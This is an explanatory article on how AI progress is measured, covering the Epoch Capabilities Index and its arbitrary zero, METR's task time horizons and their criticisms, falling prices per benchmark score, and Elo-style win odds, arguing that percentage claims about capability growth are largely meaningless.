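With one number per model, the formula accounted for 86 percent of the variation in scores. It did better on benchmarks with more data, averaging 71 percent on those with more than 25 scores and 81 percent on those with more than 40. Some of the errors had a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had found the same pattern in nearly the same data. After general capability, models differed most in how closely they fit a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which Burnham named "Claudiness".

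Ho and colleagues also repeated the fit 100 times on random selections of the benchmarks. The yearly rise of the frontier hardly changed, with a median of 0.54 units compared with 0.55 for the full set. They then checked whether the capabilities predicted the length of software task that a model can complete, which had not gone into the fit. A line fitted to about 60 percent of the models with such a measurement explained 85 percent of the variation among the rest. GPQA Diamond scores alone explained 75 percent.

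Ho and colleagues also checked whether training towards the test affected the estimates. They compared capability estimates from nine recent benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with estimates from ten on which they had not. Estimates from the first set were 0.12 units higher on average, about a fifth of a year's progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. This is mild reassurance at best, because a developer may train for a test without publishing its score, and the comparison would not detect general practice on exam-style questions if it raised scores on both sets.

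The units on the scale may not all be the same size. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, the line fitted just as well, explaining 87 percent of the variation. On the logistic curve, a rise from 50 to 73 percent is the same gain in capability as a rise from 73 to 88 percent, but on the straight line it is about one and a half times as large. The spacing between models therefore depends partly on which curve is chosen, an objection that *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* also makes.

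The spacing also doesn't always match people's impressions. In a version of the fit that included older data, GPT-4 scored 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 scored 1.0 above GPT-4, although many users found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable. They also warn that their estimates for pre-2023 models are unreliable because few scores exist.

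### Two reference models fix the scale

The scores determine the capabilities only up to a choice of zero and unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if all the capabilities and difficulties are doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by convention, giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5's estimated capability is 2.65.

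Epoch AI uses the same method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results come in, but with different fixed points, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI describes the scale as arbitrary and says it chose these values to get numbers in a convenient range. Its staff wrote in the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that they roughly planned to keep both fixed points, but the index's current documentation leaves open that they may change.

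Since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81 on the first scale, the approximate conversion is:

ECI = 87 + 23.8 × C

| | First scale | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of WinoGrande | 0 | about 87 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 |

The ECI values for GPT-4 and o3 come from Epoch AI's table for early September 2026, which uses a later fit with more data. Both are within about a point of the converted values. Yet GPT-5 is 46 percent above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the first scale and 15 percent above it on the second. The models and the method are the same, and the percentages differ only because the two scales put zero in different places.

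The conversion also lets us check the paper's forecast. Ho and colleagues extended the trend of 0.55 units a year to reach about 4.4 units in October 2028. The same trend predicts a best score of roughly 167 on the ECI scale for late November 2026. The actual best score was 173, according to Epoch AI's entry for Claude Opus 4.8, so the forecast was too low, though not by much for such a simple method. A forecast made the same way in September 2024 would also have been slightly too low, which Ho and colleagues attribute to the arrival of reasoning models.

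### The same gain as 10, 30 or 35 percent

Suppose that the best ECI score rises from 150 to 165 in a year. The percentage depends entirely on where the zero is.

| Subtracted from every score | Start | End | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 165 | 15 | 10 percent |
| 87, so that WinoGrande's difficulty is zero | 63 | 78 | 15 | 24 percent |
| 100 | 50 | 65 | 15 | 30 percent |
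| 107 | 43 | 58 | 15 | 35 percent |
| 130, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is zero | 20 | 35 | 15 | 75 percent |

As long as the benchmark difficulties shift by the same amount as the model capabilities, all five versions predict the same test scores, so no experiment could show that one of them has the right zero. The fourth version, which gives growth of 35 percent a year, is as valid as Epoch AI's own. A percentage gain on the index is therefore meaningless, whichever version it comes from.

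Differences stay the same after the change, as the fourth column shows. They depend on the size of the unit, so the same 15 points are about 0.63 units on the first scale. Ratios between differences stay the same under both changes. If the frontier rises by 10 points one year and 15 the next, progress in the second year was 1.5 times as fast on any version of the scale. Epoch AI likewise calls absolute slopes meaningless but treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress.

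Comparing one gap with another is safe for the same reason, and it tells readers more than expressing a gap as a percentage. Ho and colleagues suggest using the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit; o1-mini at its high setting is about half that distance above GPT-4. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of 8 points behind the best closed ones, which is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or four months of progress.

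### Current scores and their margins of error

Epoch AI has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, described in its *Methodology*. The formula is the same, but the calculation now starts from a wide range of possible values for each unknown and works out how probable each value is, given the observed scores, instead of finding a single best value. A model's ECI is the average of the resulting distribution for its capability, and the 90 percent interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

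The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes that scores vary less near the ends of the range. For example, if scores on a test typically differ by 10 points from an expected 50 percent, they would differ by 6 points from an expected 90 percent. To get an ECI, a model now needs at least four adjusted scores between 10 and 90 percent, which excludes models with nearly all their scores at the floor or ceiling.

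The first three models below were at or near the top of the index in the summer of 2026. The August figures come from Epoch AI's table for that month.

| Model | August 2026 | Early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 (158.2 to 169.2) | 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 (158.4 to 170.3) | 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 (154.6 to 165.9) | 157.7 (155.6 to 159.8) |
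| GPT-5 | 150 (147.3 to 156.3) | 150 (no interval) |

GPT-5.5 Pro scored less than a point above Claude Fable 5 in August and less than a point below it in September. The intervals are so wide that neither ordering is strong evidence of which model is more capable. Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) also scored too close to the leader to rank reliably.

GPT-5 has no interval in September because the current method fixes the scores of the two reference models. All the other intervals describe a model's position relative to those two, so they tend to be narrower for models that score close to them. GPT-5.1, at 149.6, has an interval about 2 points wide, while Claude Fable 5's is more than 6 points wide. Intervals are much wider for old models with few scores, such as StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small model from 2023 whose interval runs from 33 to 72.

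The intervals also leave out any uncertainty about whether the formula is right and the set of benchmarks is sensible. Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, new results for some models can move the scores of others. By late November, Claude Opus 4.8's score had risen from 157.7 to 160, at the edge of its September interval, although the model had not changed.

Comparing scores from different editions of the index can therefore mislead. The top score rose from 162.5 in early September to 173 in late November, an apparent gain of 10.5 points. But the gap between the top score and Claude Opus 4.8's score in the same edition grew from 4.8 to 13 points, a gain of about 8. A growth rate should use two scores from the same edition.

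### What a point means

The index has no maximum, and Epoch AI describes ECI values as "meaningless by themselves" and useful only for comparing models. It says a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it does not claim that anything else people care about rises in step with the index.

Under the formula, each additional point multiplies the expected odds of success on a benchmark by e^α, where α is the benchmark's slope, so the factor differs between benchmarks. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21. The expected scores below follow from those values.

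| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 135 | 30 percent | 10 percent |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59 percent | 72 percent |
| Expected score at ECI 165 | 83 percent | 98 percent |
| Relative gain from 135 to 150 | 95 percent | about 600 percent |
| Relative gain from 150 to 165 | 40 percent | 36 percent |
| Odds multiplied by, for each 15 points | 3.3 | 23 |

From 150 to 165, the relative gain on both tests is close to 35 percent, but this is a coincidence of where the models are on each curve.

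Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. A model that scores 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160. Specialised models can get a low general score despite being very good in their own field.

No ECI score represents human performance. When discussing the launch of the index, Epoch AI's staff called it an abstract number with no human baseline. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human test-takers and keeps the anchors at 130 and 150. Some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so a single order of difficulty cannot fit both groups. The extended index therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one.

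## Measures in familiar units: task length, cost and win odds

Some measures of progress use units with a true zero. A two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task whether we count in hours or minutes, and 10 cents is half of 20 cents. The odds of beating a rival model are also zero when there is no chance of winning. "35 percent a year" therefore has a definite meaning on each scale. Each year, task length grows by 35 percent, cost falls by 35 percent or the odds rise by 35 percent, but capability need not grow by 35 percent.

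### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes with a stated chance of success, usually 50 percent, where length means how long the task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections.

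| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a script that converts data to another format (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Solve an open-ended problem in machine-learning engineering |

The measurement has four steps:

1. People do the tasks against the clock. For HCAST these were professionals with about five years' experience, who worked in the same environment as the models and earned bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable time.
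2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores every run. METR counts a run as a success if it reaches a threshold based on human performance.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR also reports the point at which it crosses 80 percent.

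The curve in step 3 has this formula:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, β is the steepness of the curve and σ is the logistic function. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent. The formula resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but task difficulty is based on human working time instead of the models' scores, so the result has a unit of time.

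Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon in the original study, 59 minutes at 50 percent success and about 15 minutes at 80 percent. Its odds of success were therefore 1 to 1 on 59-minute tasks and 4 to 1 on tasks of about 15 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve of success against task length, and the odds roughly halve each time the length doubles.

| Task length | Chance of success on the curve |
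|---|---|
| 38 seconds | 99 percent |
| 15 minutes | 80 percent |
| 30 minutes | 66 percent |
| 59 minutes | 50 percent |
| 2 hours | 33 percent |
| 8 hours | 11 percent |

The top row is only an extrapolation. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

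A 50 percent chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and the chance on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's first series. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From a doubling time to a yearly rate

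Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date, for models from 2019 to early 2025. The 50 percent horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80 percent horizon doubled every 213 days. A doubling time converts to a yearly rate as follows:

yearly factor = 2^(365 ÷ doubling time in days)

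A doubling every 212 days is growth of 3.3-fold a year, and the interval runs from 2.8-fold to 4.4-fold.

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. The recent trend became steeper with the new set.

| Data | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
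| Original study, models from 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 |
| Original tasks, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 |
| Original tasks, models since 2024 | 109 days | 10 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 |
| For comparison: 35 percent a year | 2.3 years | 1.35 |

A doubling every 105 days would mean about 11-fold growth a year. At 35 percent a year, a horizon of 60 minutes would reach 81 minutes in a year, while even the slowest of METR's rates would take it to about 200 minutes. Anyone who quotes a doubling time should also give the period it covers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a doubling every four months to METR's original plot, which showed a doubling every seven months. Doubling every four months would mean 8-fold growth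 a year instead of 3.3-fold.

The change of tasks lowered the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, but raised that of Claude Opus 4.5, from two years later, from 289 to 320 minutes. The horizon therefore grew 34-fold between the two models on the old tasks and 89-fold on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would change what the horizon measures, but considers the improved set worth that change.

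A percentage can mean several things even when growth is reported as a doubling time. METR describes a change in doubling time from 165 to 131 days as 20 percent more rapid progress, because the doubling time fell by 20 percent. The same change raises the number of doublings per year by 26 percent and the yearly growth factor by 49 percent.

### How the measure ran out in 2026

METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, about twice its estimate for GPT-5.2 from two months earlier. But Lee reports that the 95 percent interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. All the models face the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would lengthen every horizon. The order of the models is therefore more certain than these intervals suggest, and much more certain than the size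 of the jump.

The next model was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added the model to its results page in May, along with a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

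To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. By 2026 it had too few tasks that models usually failed. Suppose that only ten tasks of about 16 hours determine a model's horizon, and that its curve is as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Its horizon is 24 hours if it solves six of them, 37 hours if it solves seven and 63 hours if it solves eight, so two tasks change the result by a factor of 2.6. Uncertain task lengths make the horizon even less certain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others.

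In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that this update included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

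Adding longer tasks lets a benchmark measure longer task lengths, but timing people on them is expensive. The original study used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. If four people each attempted the same month-long task, that would take four person-months of professional work, and some would probably fail.

### Criticisms of the tasks and the timings

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. A program must be able to score every task, no task involves working with others, and few have a penalty for mistakes. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that tasks this contrived provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Kwa and colleagues had already listed these differences from paid work and tried to measure their effect by rating the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as novelty, limited resources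 and real-time coordination. On HCAST tasks, each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to the rate predicted from the task's length.

Progress was about as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This partly answers Witkin, since it suggests that messiness shortens horizons without slowing their growth. But the average task had only 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the messiest work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports much shorter task lengths in company data on real work than METR's trend implies.

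Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. These times depend heavily on how well people know the project. On a few problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

An error in the human times affects the growth rate only if it varies with task length. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. In the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, task lengths are annotators' estimates, which are too short, especially for the easiest tasks. This understates the horizons of weaker models and makes growth look faster. Using these estimates, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days for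 recent models, or 37-fold growth a year. On their own tasks, they found a doubling time of 104 days for 2024 models, or 11-fold growth a year.

A reanalysis of the human times supports the trend more than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for several sources of error that METR's method ignores, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because leaving out people who gave up makes a task's estimated length too short. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the longest tasks would be longer than METR's figures suggest, and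 growth would be faster than measured.

Another criticism concerns the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption, and their more flexible curve predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is not much harder for a model than a 2-minute one. A small improvement can therefore carry a model's horizon across most of that range, and going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters for any growth rate that starts with GPT-4, whose horizon is about 4 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result bears on whether equal multiples of time are equal gains in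 capability.

In a March research note, METR (2026) acknowledged that many reasonable changes to its statistical model would lower its recent estimates of 50 percent horizons and often raise those of 80 percent horizons. That month it also corrected a mistake in how it applied regularisation.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar, and that METR's tasks would still have room to measure progress at 80 or 95 percent. METR replies that the 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at almost the same rate. Both points are correct, but a stricter bar would only briefly delay the point at which the tasks become too easy to measure progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon was about a quarter of its 50 percent horizon, and at one doubling every 131 days, models make up that factor of four in about nine months.

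Marcus also points out that the plot covers only software tasks. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Any report of a horizon in hours therefore needs to name the field.

### The price of reaching a fixed score

A longer horizon could also come from spending more on each attempt. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this by counting only results below a maximum cost. The horizon still doubled about every three months, however strict the limit. The test could understate the cost of a typical task if models succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

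Another way to include cost is to choose a score and track the lowest price at which any model reaches it. This measure still works after models reach the top of the test, because the price of a given score can keep falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates for five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, which show the price of a given score falling by about 47 percent per quarter. At that rate, the price after a year is 0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079 of the original, about a 13-fold fall.

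| What Epoch AI measured | Fall per quarter | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47 percent | 13 |
| Games and puzzles | 39 to 43 percent | 7 to 10 |
| Mathematics | 50 to 52 percent | 16 to 19 |
| A level of performance when it is new | 66 percent | 75 |
| The same level two years later | 32 percent | 4.7 |

The last two rows differ more than the benchmarks do, so the average depends heavily on how recently models first reached the scores it includes. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition lowers the price. The price in their main example fell much faster than average. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year.

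Percentages for prices have the same asymmetry as those for successes and failures. A 13-fold fall in price makes a given score 92 percent cheaper, so the same money buys 1,200 percent more answers at that score. If the price fell by 35 percent in a year, the same money would buy 54 percent more answers. Buying 35 percent more answers with the same money would require a price cut of only 26 percent.

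Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the cost of a whole test run by multiplying the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge for, by the price per token. This matters because newer models often write long chains of reasoning. If the price per token halves but a model uses ten times as many tokens, the test costs five times as much. They then fitted this equation for each benchmark:

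log(price) = a + b × log-odds of the score + c × time

The coefficient c is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the price at a constant score. If c is −2.08, the price falls by a factor of about 8 each year, since e^2.08 is about 8.

The main estimates include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. With every model included, the fall in price was slower by almost a factor of two. The estimate for programming is much less certain because it uses only 21 price points from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 138 from GPQA Diamond. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest, so a yearly figure for the cost of AI is incomplete without both the test and the score.

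Technical progress explains only part of the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can run, so competition keeps their prices close to the cost of running them. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms reduced the price about 3-fold a year. Investors may also be subsidizing prices. In a comment on the article by Roodman and Bye, Nils H. Lehr suggests that the curve would be much flatter if it included AI companies' losses. Developers may also tune cheap models to well-known tests, a caveat that Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* repeats from Epoch AI's full report.

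While the price of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best models on these tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, so some of the growth in top scores came with higher spending. To estimate how much, Gundlach and colleagues measured the yearly rise in log-odds with and without holding cost constant. On GPQA Diamond, the rise was about half as fast at constant cost. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and programming.

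For example, suppose that the log-odds of the best score rise by 2 in a year, and by 1 at constant cost. Starting from 40 percent, the best score reaches 83 percent, a relative gain of 108 percent. Someone with a fixed budget gets only to 64 percent, a relative gain of 61 percent. Both figures are correct, but headlines that don't mention cost nearly always use the first.

### Doubled odds are not doubled ability

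The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to turn the votes on leaderboards such as Arena into ratings. It assigns each competitor a positive strength s:

chance that A beats B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

The odds that A wins are therefore s(A) ÷ s(B). If A has twice B's strength, it wins two comparisons out of three. Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, express the same relation on a logarithmic scale:

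odds that A beats B = 10^((rating of A − rating of B) ÷ 400)

| Rating lead | Odds of winning | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50 percent |
| 49 | 1.33 | 57 percent |
| 52 | 1.35 | 57 percent |
| 120 | 2.00 | 67 percent |
| 400 | 10.0 | 91 percent |

The gap between the best closed and open-weight models on Arena was 49 points in March 2026, which Stanford HAI gave as 3.4 percent of the ratings. With that gap, the higher-rated model's odds of winning a comparison are 33 percent better than even. If "35 percent a year" referred to win odds, each year's best model would beat the previous year's in 57 percent of comparisons.

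The two methods differ mainly in how they calculate the ratings. A chess federation updates a player's Elo rating after each game by adding K × (result − expected result), where K is a fixed number. If K is 32 and the players have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. Updating after each game suits human players, whose strength changes over time. A released model usually stays the same, so a leaderboard can fit the Bradley–Terry strengths to all the votes at once, and the order of the votes does not affect the ratings.

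Win odds depend on the contest as well as on the competitors. A sprinter who is always 1 percent faster than a rival wins every race, so the odds are infinite although the difference in speed is small. In games with more luck, the better player's odds are closer to even. If A wins 60 percent of single games against B, A's odds are 1.5 in a single game, 1.84 in a best-of-three match and 2.45 in a best-of-seven match.

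The choice of questions has a similar effect on a leaderboard. A model's lead can grow because users ask harder questions, even if the model has not changed. Suppose voters choose at random on easy questions, where both answers are good, but prefer the newer model's answer 90 percent of the time on hard ones. If a fifth of the questions are hard, the newer model wins 58 percent of the votes, and its odds are 38 percent better than even. If half are hard, it wins 70 percent, and its odds are 133 percent better than even.

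The formula also assumes that odds multiply along a chain of models. If A has odds of 2 against B, and B has odds of 2 against C, then A should have odds of 4 against C and win 80 percent of the votes. People who vote partly on style may not be so consistent. They might prefer A to B for its accuracy and B to C for its clarity, but C to A because A's answers are too long. A single strength per model cannot represent such a cycle, so the fit averages over it. The resulting odds depend on which pairs were compared most often, and on any selective release of the kind that inflated some Arena ratings.

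## Whether AI capability has a scale on which percentages make sense

Hours, dollars and win odds all allow percentages, but someone who says that language models improve by 35 percent a year usually means that the models themselves are becoming more capable. In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, then a contractor with the research organisation Forethought, argued that none of the usual measures supports a claim of that kind. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

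- Claims about rates need a scale with equal steps, and percentages also need a true zero.
- A benchmark score measures success on a test, which only correlates with the capability people care about.
- The link between the two keeps models in roughly the right order but does not preserve the distances between them.
- Scores can therefore show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

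### Which claims need equal steps

We can rank models, or measure how many months one trails another, without a capability scale that has equal steps. If today's best open-weight model matches the best closed model of four months ago, it is four months behind, whatever numbers we assign to their abilities. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay that makes much the same case as Lewis, also accepts rankings and milestones but rejects claims that models are halfway to some goal.

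A claim that progress has sped up needs more, because this year's gain must be larger than last year's. Lewis grants that people can sometimes compare gaps without a unit. Most people would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between the United States and Iceland, although nobody has a unit of democracy. Two successive years of AI progress are much harder to compare this way, because the gains may be close in size. A claim of "35 percent a year", however, does need a unit, as well as a true zero.

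### When a test measures the ability itself

Percentages seem to make sense for sprint times, because a race measures speed directly. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter.

Football skill is different because the idea is too vague to determine which measure is right. Running speed helps a player and is easy to time, but the greatest players do not run ten times as fast as ordinary professionals. If we measure skill by championships won or money earned, the difference can be enormous. Zinedine Zidane could be slightly better than an average professional or a hundred times better, depending on the measure.

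School exams have the same weakness. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 has given 50 percent more correct answers than one who gets 4, but few people would call the first pupil 50 percent better at mathematics. If the teacher added five questions that both could answer, the marks would be 11 and 9 out of 15, and the lead would shrink to 22 percent.

On most benchmarks, as on most exams, a 35 percent higher score does not mean 35 percent more capability. The percentage has a clear meaning when the test samples the work someone wants done. If a company uses a model only to sort invoices and tests it on a random sample of those invoices, a 35 percent rise in the score means 35 percent more invoices sorted correctly. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is less critical of OpenAI's GDPval for a similar reason: GDPval is meant to sample knowledge work representatively.

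### Why order survives better than distance

In an example in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, FrontierMath has 300 problems. If a model's score on a set of that size rises by 20 percentage points, it has solved 60 more problems. The same gain could come from becoming better at mathematics in general or from learning one technique that solves 60 similar problems.

The value of a given gain also depends on the job. An autopilot that goes from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability makes a tenth as many errors, while one that goes from 50 to 60 percent remains useless. For a model used to search for scientific breakthroughs, raising the success rate from 0 to 1 percent may matter more than any later improvement.

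Even the ranking of models by capability is sometimes unclear. The essay gives the example of one model that solves about 40 percent of the problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers and 20 percent of those in Tier 4, and another that solves 60 percent of the former and 5 percent of the latter. It reports roughly this pattern for two versions of Google's Gemini 3. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems get.

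Lewis argues that nobody knows how benchmark scores distort differences in ability well enough to correct for the distortion. He does not prove that the scores distort those differences in any particular way, and his argument would no longer apply to an ability if researchers could establish how scores relate to it.

### The curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

If Epoch AI is right that equal gains on its index, the ECI, are equally impressive, the index supports claims that progress has sped up or slowed down, but not claims that capability grew by a given percentage.

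Lewis objects that the equal steps come from the formula. A curve other than the logistic one would turn the same scores into different distances.

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, where the problem is easier to see. Test makers traditionally rank people by total score, then assign IQs that follow a bell curve with an average of 100. Because they chose a bell curve, going from the 50th to the 84th percentile adds the same 15 points as going from about the 98th to the 99.9th.

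The logistic curve does not clearly fit the benchmark data better than a straight line. The straight line that Ho and colleagues tried had a slightly lower mean squared error, but the logistic curve did slightly better on the Akaike information criterion, another standard measure of fit. Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem. ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of scores.

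There is also a rival formula that fits exactly as well. Write c for e^C and d for e^D, where C is a model's capability and D is a test's difficulty. The ECI formula then becomes:

score = c^α ÷ (c^α + d^α)

Each test still has a difficulty d and a slope α, and every predicted score is the same as before. But if a model's C rises by the same amount each year, its c is now multiplied by the same factor each year. Progress is therefore linear in C and exponential in c, and no benchmark result could support one scale over the other.

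The new scale has a true zero, since a model with c = 0 would fail every test, but it does not give a fixed percentage. The frontier's yearly rise of 0.55 units of C multiplies c by e^0.55, or 1.73, which is growth of 73 percent a year. That figure depends on the size of the unit, which was set by choosing WinoGrande as the test with a slope of 1. If Ho and colleagues had given a slope of 1 to a test twice as steep, the same results would show growth of 200 percent a year. A test half as steep would give 32 percent, and a test slightly steeper than that would give 35 percent.

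### Tests with curves of their own

Lewis has a stronger objection to the assumption that all benchmarks share the same curve shape. Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to every benchmark, varying the difficulty and slope. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way. Some benchmarks' results look more S-shaped than others, and there are too few scores to determine each curve.

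Statisticians can use Mokken scaling to avoid assuming a particular curve for how the chance of success on an item changes with ability. Each item may have its own curve, as long as a more able test-taker is never less likely to succeed. The results then determine only the order of the test-takers. If abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 explain four successive models' scores, abilities of 1, 5, 6 and 20 explain them equally well once the curves are redrawn to match. The same scores are therefore consistent with steady progress or with two leaps separated by a small gain.

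Researchers design new tests to separate current models. If progress were slowing, but each new test were only a little harder than the last and covered a narrower range of ability, scores on every new test would still climb quickly, and progress would look steady. The ECI can allow for this by giving narrow tests steeper slopes, but that distinguishes narrow tests from fast progress only if the curves relating score to capability have the same basic shape for every test. The index also rests on little data, roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models, whereas a test of human ability may have hundreds of questions that thousands of people have answered.

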